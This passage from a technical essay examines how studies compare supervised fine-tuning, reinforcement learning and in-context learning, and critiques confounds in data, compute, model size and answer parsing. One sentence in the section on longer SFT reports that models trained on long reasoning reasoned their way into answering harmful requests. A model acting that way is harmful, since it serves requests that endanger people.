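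| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 90.8 / 58.2 | 95.4 / 91.5 | 51.7 / 44.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.6 / 69.9 | 97.1 / 95.8 | 63.0 / 65.8 |
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion) | 98.9 / 67.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 | 76.2 / 70.1 |

Without worked examples in the prompt, the base model scored higher than its instruction-tuned counterpart in seven of the eight pairs on GSM8K and in six on MedCalc. Munjal and colleagues conclude that the benefits of instruction tuning are unstable and don't reliably hold when the domain changes.

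However, the base and instruction-tuned models didn't answer under the same conditions. The experimenters forced each of a base model's 20 answers to begin with a different token, so the answers differed. They sampled the instruction-tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, where a model nearly always picks its most likely token, so its 20 answers are probably close to identical. If a model solves a question on 30% of attempts, 20 independent attempts will include a correct one 99.9% of the time ($1 - 0.7^{20}$), but 20 copies of one attempt will be correct only 30% of the time. The instruction-tuned models also had to put their answers in a fixed computer-readable format, while a small language model extracted the base models' answers from ordinary text.

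The GSM8K scores suggest that conditions like these affected the results. The tuned Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, solved 67.6% of the grade-school problems, while the tuned Qwen3, with 0.6 billion, solved 84.8%. Kimi K2 reached 95.8% when the prompt included eight worked examples, so it could evidently already do the arithmetic.

Some of the MedCalc results also look like copying errors. The base versions of SmolLM and the small Llama have identical scores in six of the seven categories. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, given no examples, has the same scores in all seven categories as the 0.6-billion-parameter version given one example.

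Even a flawless version of this experiment couldn't show which part of instruction tuning caused a difference. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge this and list the data mixture, the loss function and the use of preference training among the components they did not isolate. Isolating them requires training models for that purpose.

### Crossing methods with datasets

In a crossed design, the tester starts from one pretrained model, trains a copy with every method on every dataset, and scores all the copies on the same test prompts. The prompts have to be out-of-distribution relative to every dataset in the comparison. Here is the smallest version, with invented OOD scores:

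| | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Lead of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Dataset 2 | 61 | 62 | 1 |
| Gain from dataset 2 | 11 | 2 | |

Reinforcement learning is better by 10 points on the first dataset and by 1 point on the second, so "the effect of the method" has no single value. The average, 5.5 points, describes neither dataset. The same goes for the effect of the data, which is 11 points with SFT and 2 with reinforcement learning. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size here is

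$$(62 - 61) - (60 - 50) = -9 \text{ points}$$

Now suppose that one company releases the SFT model trained on dataset 1 and another releases the reinforcement learning model trained on dataset 2. Outsiders see scores of 50 and 62. The method accounts for 10 of the 12 points if they change the method first and then the data, but for 1 point if they change the data first, and neither order is more correct.

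With the opposite pairing, outsiders would see SFT at 61 and reinforcement learning at 60. They might conclude that SFT is slightly better, although it is worse on both datasets. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes the same problem for game-playing agents. When two agents differ in both training algorithm and curriculum, a tester can compare only the combinations of algorithm and curriculum.

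A ceiling on performance can cause an interaction. The scores of 61 and 62 may be close because the pretrained model can't do much better on this test, however it is trained. Training an oracle model on the test distribution would help check this. If the oracle scores 63, the methods had almost no room to differ on dataset 2, but if it scores 85, something else must explain the close scores.

The 9-point interaction could also be due to chance. It combines the sampling error of four scores, so with 500 unpaired test prompts it is only just convincing. Each cell also needs its own learning-rate search and training runs with several random seeds. With three learning rates and three seeds, the four cells would require 36 runs.

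The choice of training dataset can affect accuracy as much as the differences researchers usually report between methods. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used SFT to fine-tune the same 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public reasoning datasets. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. A researcher who used a different one of these datasets for each method could therefore measure a large difference even if the methods were identical.

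### What "the same data" can mean

Each row of the crossed table requires a dataset that both SFT and reinforcement learning can use. Kirk and colleagues, however, trained their summarisers on the same Reddit posts but with different feedback.

SFT and reinforcement learning can use the same prompts and differ in almost everything else. In a hypothetical case, the software firm has 10,000 prompts, each with one example answer. SFT goes through them three times. Reinforcement learning goes through the prompts once, samples 16 rollouts for each, and trains on all 160,000 scored rollouts.

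To compare the compute, assume that each answer is 500 tokens long and ignore the prompts. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and generating a token takes about 2. SFT then needs

$$10{,}000 \times 3 \times 500 \times 6 = 90 \text{ million operations per parameter}$$

and reinforcement learning needs

$$160{,}000 \times 500 \times (2 + 6) = 640 \text{ million}$$

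which is about seven times as much, without counting the reward model. The firm can correct any one of these inequalities, but only by creating or leaving others:

| Matched on | What SFT gets | What reinforcement learning gets | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10,000 prompts, one answer each | 10,000 prompts, 16 rollouts each | Number and source of answers, feedback, compute |
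| Number of answers | 16 written answers to each prompt | 16 rollouts for each prompt | Source of answers, feedback, compute |
| Feedback | The best-scoring of 16 rollouts for each prompt | All 16 rollouts and their scores | Number of answers used for training, compute |
| Compute | About 71,000 prompts with answers | 10,000 prompts, 16 rollouts each | Prompts, source of answers, feedback |

The source of the answers matters because a written answer can contain things the model being trained doesn't know. If a stronger model wrote the answers, SFT passes on some of that model's skill. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model being trained already produces at least occasionally. So when SFT on a stronger model's answers beats reinforcement learning, the reason may be the stronger model and not the SFT objective.

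Matching on feedback gives SFT access to the reward model, much as in the expert iteration that AlpacaFarm includes. The match is still imperfect because reinforcement learning also trains on low-scoring rollouts, and its later rollouts come from a model that has already improved. The firm could also match the source of the answers by saving every rollout from the reinforcement learning run and fine-tuning a fresh copy on the successful ones. At some point, though, removing more differences would remove essential parts of the methods being compared.

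The choice of what to match depends on the decision the result will inform. If a firm's experts have written 10,000 prompts and won't write more, it should match on prompts and not limit how each method uses them. If prompts are plentiful and processors are scarce, it should match on compute, preferably measured in hours, because generating text one token at a time uses the hardware less efficiently than training does. A researcher who wants to know whether the reinforcement learning objective itself improves generalisation needs to match feedback and rollouts. An advantage that holds under more than one kind of matching is better evidence than one tested only under the kind that was easiest to set up.

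### What made CLIP robust

Image classification researchers faced the same problem with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. Ordinary ImageNet models typically lose about 12 points of accuracy between the ImageNet test set and ImageNet-V2, but CLIP lost about 6. CLIP differed from earlier models in its dataset and loss function as well as in its use of language, which was the obvious explanation for the smaller drop. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these possible causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

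The researchers first kept the images fixed and changed what the model learned from them. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they could recover the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its images. One network learned to match each image to its text, as CLIP does, and another learned to predict the class labels of the same images.

The network trained on text scored 31.5% on ImageNet and the one trained on labels scored 48.7%, so comparing their drops in accuracy on shifted test sets would have been misleading. Fang and colleagues instead compared effective robustness, which takes the in-distribution score into account. On most of the shifted test sets, both kinds of model followed about the same line relating in-distribution accuracy to shifted accuracy, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

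The next experiment used different images, from YFCC-15M, a collection of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. A CLIP model trained on it scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted test sets. A second model learned first from the images alone, then from class labels. To get the labels, the researchers searched each caption for the names of ImageNet classes and kept the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. Both models exceeded the effective robustness of models trained on ImageNet by similar amounts.

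The choice of images therefore affected robustness under both training methods, while the choice of method had almost no effect with either set of images. Other possible explanations for CLIP's robustness were no better supported. Miller and colleagues found that more data from the same source doesn't lift models above the line, which is evidence against dataset size. Models trained on ImageNet with losses like CLIP's gained little or no robustness, and changing the wording of CLIP's prompts didn't explain its robustness either.

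Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness almost entirely to its more diverse training images. Their experiments show that the choice of images matters, but not that diversity is the reason, because YFCC and ImageNet also differ in how people selected the photographs. They also couldn't retrain on OpenAI's private collection. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) says the experiments showed that such comparisons must control for the pretraining dataset. But it notes that the models had low accuracy, and it still describes the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

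Captions helped CLIP indirectly, because they let developers train on far more varied images without paying people to label them. RLHF has a similar advantage over SFT, since it can train on prompts that nobody has answered. Training both methods on the same prompts removes this advantage. That is right for a question about the training objective, but it would mislead a developer deciding what to do with a million unanswered prompts.

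### Model size as a hidden difference

In-context learning adapts a model by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Some researchers reported that it generalises better out of distribution than fine-tuning, but most comparisons used in-context learning with very large models, such as GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), and fine-tuning with much smaller ones, such as RoBERTa-large (350 million).

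*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with seven OPT models, all pretrained on the same data. Both methods used 16 examples, and the experimenters repeated each test with ten different samples. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with examples from one of two standard datasets, RTE or MNLI. The OOD test came from HANS, which contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words even when neither follows from the other. The table gives fine-tuning's lead over in-context learning in OOD accuracy, in percentage points.

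| Size of both models | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0 | 0 |
| 350 million | +1 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +1 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Fine-tuning at 350 million parameters scores 9 points lower with RTE and 7 points lower with MNLI than in-context learning at 30 billion, which is in effect the comparison earlier studies made. At equal size, fine-tuning almost never scores lower. The effect of method therefore also interacts with model size. The zero differences between methods for the smallest models aren't evidence that the methods are equally good, because small models did badly on HANS with either method.

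The methods still weren't matched on compute, because fine-tuning went through its 16 examples 40 times. The experimenters could also choose among versions of the model saved during fine-tuning, while in-context learning has only one. For the table, they chose the version with the best ID accuracy. When they chose by accuracy on HANS, smaller fine-tuned models generalised well too, but that choice uses the OOD test to select the model.

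### Varying the data under one method

In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) kept the training method fixed and varied the number of different instructions in the training data. In their first, artificial task, a small model received a string of letters and a rule, such as replacing "iss" with "art", and had to apply the rule once, turning "mississippi" into "martissippi". Each model trained on one million examples, and only the number of distinct rules in those examples varied.

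Networks trained on more than 1,000 rules reliably applied new ones, with fewer than 1,000 examples of each training rule. Those trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new ones even with more than 3,000 examples of each training rule, so more examples of the same rules would probably not have helped.

Then they fine-tuned Mistral, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on mixtures of real data. UltraInteract contains problems in mathematics, programming and logic, while OpenOrca and Alpaca contain more varied instructions. The instruction-following scores come from IFEval.

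| Training data | Average of all benchmarks | Instruction following | Average without instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 39.1 | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract and 10,000 OpenOrca | 44.9 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract and 10,000 Alpaca | 44.8 | 36.4 | 51.5 |
| 80,000 UltraInteract | 41.7 | 24.7 | 51.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding variety to the training data works better than adding more of the same. Variety does raise the overall average more, but most of its advantage over the largest set comes from the instruction-following benchmark. Without that benchmark, 80,000 UltraInteract examples do as well as the best mixture of 20,000.

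Variety may not be the only reason for the gain in instruction following. OpenOrca and Alpaca consist largely of ordinary requests, which are closer to IFEval's prompts than mathematics problems are, so the mixed sets are both more varied and closer to the test. The string experiment separates these two factors better because the number of rules can change without the training rules becoming more like the test rules. With real data, the tester could add a second narrow dataset that is no closer to IFEval than UltraInteract is. If instruction following still improved, variety would be the better explanation.

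Like LENS, *Only-IF* used a single training method, so it can't show whether the effect of the data depends on the method. Reinforcement learning might need more or fewer rules than SFT. A program can check the answers in the string task, so repeating the experiment with RLVR would be an easy way to fill in the other column of the crossed table.

### Pretraining as a third factor

A crossed design that starts from one pretrained model shows how methods and datasets compare for that model, but the result may not hold for others. In Janiak and colleagues' safety tests, DPO did better than KTO when both started from LLaMA, but worse when they started from Qwen2.

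Some results hold across base models. *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (2025) trained three models of about 7 billion parameters on each of several datasets, then tested them on table-reading tasks from outside the training data. For all three models, data from the TableLLM project gave the best results on the largest number of these tasks.

Two pretrained models, two training methods and two datasets make eight combinations, which is often affordable. But a tester has to choose from existing pretrained models, which differ in size, pretraining text and design all at once. Few testers can afford to pretrain several large models with controlled differences, and most developers don't publish their pretraining data.

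Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, propose an adjustment that takes less compute. They give every model the same task-specific fine-tuning before comparing them. They point out that many developers now include instruction data or exam-style questions in pretraining, or choose the pretraining mixture by its benchmark scores, which they call "training on the test task". This can happen without any test item being in the training data, so removing duplicates won't correct for it.

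They tested 56 base models and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $c_e$ is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

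They fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The table also includes a check of the method, in which they gave some of the older models a head start by fine-tuning them on the task data. All figures are leads in percentage points.

| Comparison | Test | Before the shared fine-tuning | After it |
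|---|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer over older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with a head start over the same models without one | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with a head start over the same models without one | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

Training models on the task beforehand gave them a lead about as large as the newer models had, and the shared fine-tuning removed it. This supports the explanation that newer models did better mainly because they had more training on the task.

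Another experiment shows that some of that practice was with the multiple-choice format. ARC and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability, and newer models had almost no lead on them. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. The facts and stories in the questions hadn't changed, so newer models must have been better at the format.

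#### What shared training leaves unequal

Fine-tuning all models on a task gives them similar practice at it, but leaves other differences from pretraining in place. For example, a model pretrained on more medical text will still have more medical knowledge. The models still differ in training compute, so the comparison also needs a regression to account for it.

The result may also depend on the data chosen for the shared training. Wang and Heckel note that the multiple-choice training questions used for MMLU are mostly about reading comprehension, while MMLU tests knowledge. Their 16-point spread between four reasoning datasets shows how much an adjusted score could change with a different dataset.

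Wang and Heckel propose replacing the shared dataset with reinforcement learning on the test questions themselves. The model first trains on one question with a known answer, then on the other questions without their answers, where it is rewarded for answers that match the majority of its own attempts. In published results, fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math had beaten the base model by 27 points on average. After they gave all the models this training, the gap nearly disappeared, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its lead.

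They take this as a sign that many reported gains from SFT and RLVR reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But the adjustment is itself reinforcement learning. With the settings they report, the base model trained on about 40,000 of its own rollouts before the final test. We would also expect it to catch up if reinforcement learning improved reasoning quickly. The earlier scores came from other papers, so part of the change may also be due to different test conditions.

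Shared training on the task has a more basic drawback for an OOD test, which is that it makes the task familiar to every model. If the software firm fine-tunes two models on questions that raise several problems at once, it can no longer measure how well either handles such questions without training on them. It can avoid this by testing both models before and after the shared training. Suppose model A leads by 12 points before and 1 point after. A customer who uses the models as released benefits from the 12-point lead, but a developer who plans to fine-tune on such questions has little reason to prefer A.

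## The dispute over whether reinforcement learning generalises better

In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, RLHF had a clearly smaller generalisation gap than SFT on only one test set. Since 2025, most of the argument has been about RLVR on mathematics, puzzles and games. The two sides often agree on the results, but they trained their SFT models on very different data.

### New rules for familiar tasks

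Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for reinforcement learning in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which accepts images and text, on two tasks. In a card game, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. In a navigation task, it follows written directions through city streets.

The OOD test changed a rule in each task and stated the new one in the prompt. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the street navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use "left" and "right". Separate experiments kept the rules and changed the images, from black suits to red ones and from New York to cities around the world.

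Both methods started from the same model, already trained with some SFT, and used equal compute after that. The table gives OOD scores in per cent.

| OOD test | What the score counts | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | Hands solved | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new rule | Hands solved | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
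| Streets as text, new rule | Correct steps | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Streets as images, new rule | Correct steps | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, new colour | Hands solved | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Streets as images, new cities | Routes completed | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Every score rose with reinforcement learning and fell with further SFT. Under the new card rule, though, reinforcement learning gained only 3 to 3.5 points. In the street images, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes. With 45% of steps right, a ten-step route would succeed about 0.03% of the time if the steps were independent. The test in new cities has 18 routes, so SFT's decline there is from three routes to two, while reinforcement learning went from three to fourteen.

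SFT and RL were compared at equal compute, but RL has to generate answers as well as train on them. Chu and colleagues estimate that generating answers in the card game takes twice as much compute as training on them, so SFT trained on three times as many tokens. Those tokens were repetitive, because the game has only 1,820 possible hands if suits and order are ignored, and every training prompt stated the same rule.

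The two methods also used different training formats. The test allowed several attempts at a hand, with a message after each failure. Reinforcement learning used this format too, but the SFT examples were single correct answers. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt, reinforcement learning improved the OOD score by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 for ten attempts. They also tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and failure messages, and OOD performance still fell. They concluded that the problem was SFT itself, not its data. However, those examples came from the same card game, so they don't test whether a wider range of rules would have helped.

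Reinforcement learning failed in every run without prior SFT, because the pretrained model's text was so rambling that the program couldn't extract an answer to reward. It also couldn't restore the OOD performance of a model that had already overfitted badly.

### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that had become good at mathematics had also improved at other tasks. They tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models on other kinds of reasoning, such as science questions, programming and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation. Their Transferability Index measures how well a model's abilities carry over from one domain to another.

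According to the summary in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics improved both on reasoning tasks and on tasks that need little reasoning, while SFT models often got worse at the latter.

Released models differ in much more than training method, so comparing them can't isolate the method's effect as a crossed design would. Huan and colleagues also trained their own models, using answers from Qwen3-32B for SFT. This comes closer to isolating the method, but the result still depends on the source of the SFT answers and the length of SFT training.

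### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

Lin and colleagues suspected that SFT models failed under new rules because the rule in their training prompts never changed. A model can then learn to ignore that part of the prompt. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training data consisted of 3,981 positions on a 6-by-6 grid with one box, each paired with the correct move (up, down, left or right).

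In one Sokoban test, the prompt renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4. The Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles with the old names and none with the new ones. When the experimenters kept the new prompt but accepted only the old names in scoring, the model solved 93%. It could still play Sokoban but kept using the old names despite the instruction.

The remedy was to name the moves with four random words in each training example and define those words in the prompt. For the card game, it was to vary the values of the face cards. Another variant added worked reasoning to the example answers. The table gives the percentage of puzzles and hands that Qwen solved.

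| Training | Sokoban: old move names | Sokoban: numbered moves | Sokoban: larger grid, two boxes | Cards: face cards count as 5 | Cards: Chu and colleagues' new rule | Cards: five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT, worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
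| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 22 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that varied prompts largely solve the problem that Chu and colleagues reported. Varied prompts do solve it for Sokoban, but they raised the score only from 6% to 7% on the card rule that Chu and colleagues tested. That rule requires arithmetic with 11, 12 and 13, which never came up in training, and the improvement on it came from worked reasoning.

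The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with reinforcement learning on the same task. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and kept the correct ones. So the experiment shows that SFT can match reinforcement learning on these tasks when its training examples come from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

The comparison favours SFT in other ways too. The table has no row for reinforcement learning with varied prompts. Without varied prompts, SFT with worked reasoning solved 22% of Sokoban puzzles and reinforcement learning solved 55% when the moves had arbitrary names such as "&" and "M". The Llama model solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after reinforcement learning, so it had hardly learned the task. For every method, Lin and colleagues reported the saved version with the best average score across the tests, including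 the OOD ones.

Contradictory prompts might also have hurt SFT in the original experiment. The example prompt that Chu and colleagues published for the new card rule gives the face cards the values 11, 12 and 13 in one line and 10 in another. If the prompts used in the experiment had the same error, a model that kept using 10 was following one of two conflicting instructions. This can't be the main cause of SFT's poor results, though, because Lin and colleagues' prompts stated one rule consistently and SFT on answers alone still scored 6% or less.

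### Training for longer on better solutions

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suggest that some earlier studies stopped SFT too soon. They trained the pretrained Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions by Qwen3-32B, all with correct final answers. After one pass through the data, as in Huan and colleagues' experiments, the model was much better at mathematics but little better, or worse, at other things. Over eight passes, its scores on programming, science and instruction following first dipped and then rose above the pretrained model's.

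The next table shows how much the result depends on the solutions. Every row after the first gives percentage scores for Qwen3-14B after eight passes. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

| Training data | MATH500 | Programming | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
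| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| The same, with only the final summary and answer | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath, with lower-quality solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| An arithmetic game, with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

SFT on NuminaMath lowered every score, even in mathematics. A researcher would conclude that SFT damages a model or that it transfers well, depending on whether they used only that dataset or only the long solutions. The most surprising result is that the arithmetic game, which has almost no mathematical variety, improved programming and science more than short solutions to real mathematics problems did. Ren and colleagues infer that the model picks up habits such as checking a step and going back after a mistake.

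Stronger pretrained models gained more. With the long solutions, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 improved by only 2 points in programming, compared with 18 for the larger model, and models with fewer than 8 billion parameters gained little or got worse. Training on long reasoning also made models less safe, because they sometimes produced reasoning that justified answering a harmful request and then answered it.

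These experiments disprove the strong claim that SFT on mathematics can't transfer. But they vary only SFT, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning on the same problems would have transferred better.

### Matching the number of rollouts

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics problems from the public DAPO dataset. Reinforcement learning with eight rollouts per problem raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 42.7 to 50.9. It also raised the average on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, including science, planning, medicine and common sense, from 33.8 to 43.8.

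An ordinary SFT run would use one answer per problem, and so far fewer answers than reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues therefore built SFT datasets of increasing size. They sampled the answers from two models: Qwen3-14B, and the Qwen2.5-7B model that had just been through reinforcement learning. With the second model's answers, the results were as follows:

- With one correct answer for each problem it could solve (14,512 examples), SFT averaged 38.7 outside mathematics.
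- With as many correct answers to each problem as reinforcement learning had produced (39,623), it came close to reinforcement learning.
- With the same total number of rollouts (138,264, of which 98,641 had wrong final answers), it averaged 43.7, level with reinforcement learning.

Replacing 10% of the largest set with Qwen3-14B's answers gave 44.4. Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that SFT can generalise better than reinforcement learning, but the evidence is weak. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so the 0.6-point lead over reinforcement learning has a standard error of about 0.6. The 44.4 is also the best result from three mixtures, and they trained each model only once. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the 90/10 mixture scored 41.3 and reinforcement learning 42.5. The best mixture there was 50/50, at 42.6. It is safer to treat SFT and reinforcement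 learning as tied for both models.

Adding 98,641 wrong answers helped. Hou and colleagues had two language models grade a sample of these answers, and one judged the reasoning correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases, the other in 82%. Swapping about 10,000 of the wrong answers for new correct ones left the average almost unchanged, at 43.4. This suggests that many different attempts at a problem are useful even when they reach a wrong answer, although the swap replaced only a tenth of the wrong answers.

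#### Whose answers SFT learned from

SFT's tie with reinforcement learning depends on using answers that reinforcement learning had already improved. SFT on 138,264 rollouts from Qwen3-14B instead averaged 36.7, a gain of 2.9 points over the pretrained model, compared with a gain of 10.0 for reinforcement learning. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-8B, which scored 39.7 after SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers and 42.5 after reinforcement learning.

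Hou and colleagues have shown that the SFT objective can reproduce the generalisation of a model trained with reinforcement learning, given enough of that model's answers. This counts against the idea that SFT can only memorise. It doesn't show that a developer could skip reinforcement learning, since somebody has to run it first to produce the answers. Producing the SFT model requires the reinforcement learning run, the sampling of new answers and the SFT itself.

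Even with the same number of rollouts, SFT and reinforcement learning train on different content, because the SFT answers all came from the finished model rather than from the reinforcement learning run. SFT on rollouts saved from the run would remove this difference.

#### Scores below guessing

Some of the SFT models scored below chance on MMLU-Pro. Guessing among its ten options gives about 10%, but the model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%. Forgetting alone wouldn't lower the score that far if the model still picked an option each time, so the scoring program most likely couldn't find an answer in most of its output.

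Other scores support this. The same model kept its improvement in mathematics and scored 42.1 on BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, close to the reinforcement learning model's 42.9. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, SFT on mathematics raised MMLU-Pro scores, for example from 55.2% to 69.5% for Qwen3-8B. Hou and colleagues' appendices describe the benchmarks and the chat format but don't report how many answers the program failed to read.

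The measured score is roughly the share of answers that are readable multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. If 43% of answers are readable and 45% of those are right, the score is about 19%. If readable answers were no better than guesses, a score of 1.1% would mean that only about 11% of answers were readable.

Removing MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+ from the average greatly changes the comparison. The SFT models in this table learned from one answer per problem.

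| Model | Average of all twelve | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro+ | Average of the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8 | 9.2 | 21.0 | 37.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 43.8 | 45.7 | 31.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT on the reinforcement learning model's answers | 38.7 | 19.4 | 13.8 | 43.2 |
| SFT on 70% of those and 30% from Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 21.3 | 15.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 34.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 41.7 |

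On the other ten benchmarks, the 70/30 mixture already matches reinforcement learning, using about a ninth as many answers. Much of the apparent gain from the larger datasets could therefore come from more readable answers on just two benchmarks. Readers can't check this because the published results for the larger datasets are averages over all twelve.

Part of reinforcement learning's gain may also come from producing answers that the scoring program can read. The pretrained model scored 9.2 on MMLU-Pro and 10.9 on BIG-bench Hard, which suggests that the program couldn't read many of its answers either. These two benchmarks, together with MMLU-Pro+ and a planning test, account for 88% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The average gain on the remaining eight was 1.7 points. However, some of those eight, such as ARC, are normally scored by comparing the probabilities the model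 assigns to fixed answers. Unreadable output can't affect these scores, but the model also can't reason in writing before it answers, so they could miss a real improvement in reasoning.

The cause may resemble what Lin and colleagues found in Sokoban. Hou and colleagues ended every reinforcement learning prompt by asking for the final answer in a box, a mathematical notation. If the SFT examples included the same request, the model may have kept boxing its answers when a benchmark asked for another form. The reinforcement learning prompts used only that request, yet the resulting model scored 45.7% on MMLU-Pro. Reinforcement learning may therefore better preserve a model's ability to follow other formats. That matters to anyone whose software reads the answers, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

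Testers can separate the two by reading a sample of answers from each model, reporting the share that the scoring program can't parse, and rescoring with one that accepts more formats. They can also put one worked example of the required format in the prompt.

#### More answers or more passes

Hou and colleagues also checked whether the larger datasets helped only because SFT ran for longer. When they cut the number of rollouts per problem and made more passes through the smaller dataset to keep compute the same, performance outside mathematics fell.

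Hou and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Ren and colleagues, who found repetition better than new data. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on GPQA, and one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. But Hou and colleagues trained their model on each problem about eight times in either case, with eight different answers or with one answer repeated. In Ren and colleagues' single pass, the model was trained on each problem only once. The two results would be consistent if a model benefits from returning to the same problem, and benefits more when it gets a different solution each time.

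Hou and colleagues' explanation is that more rollouts include more of the rare ways to solve a problem. A language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods. One rollout per problem covered 101 of them and eight covered 132, counting only methods that appeared at least 100 times. When the researchers removed the rare methods from the training data, the trained model used such methods correctly on MMLU-Pro 40 times instead of 108. If those counts cover the whole benchmark of about 12,000 questions, 68 more correct answers would add about half a percentage point, so rare methods could hardly explain differences of 20 points or more.

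They also prove, for a very simple network, that SFT generalises worse than reinforcement learning when some methods are too rare in the SFT data. The proof assumes that one method dominates the SFT data, while reinforcement learning rewards all correct methods equally. The difference could arise this way, but in practice reinforcement learning can also settle on whichever method the model already uses most often.

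### Does training on a model's own answers change it less?

The main argument that the method itself makes a difference is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers and so changes it less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal make this argument in *RL's Razor* (2025). According to Lin and colleagues' summary, *RL's Razor* found that models adapted to new tasks with SFT forgot more than those adapted with reinforcement learning, and that the distribution of their answers also shifted more. Huan and colleagues likewise found that models trained with reinforcement learning stayed closer to their pretrained versions.

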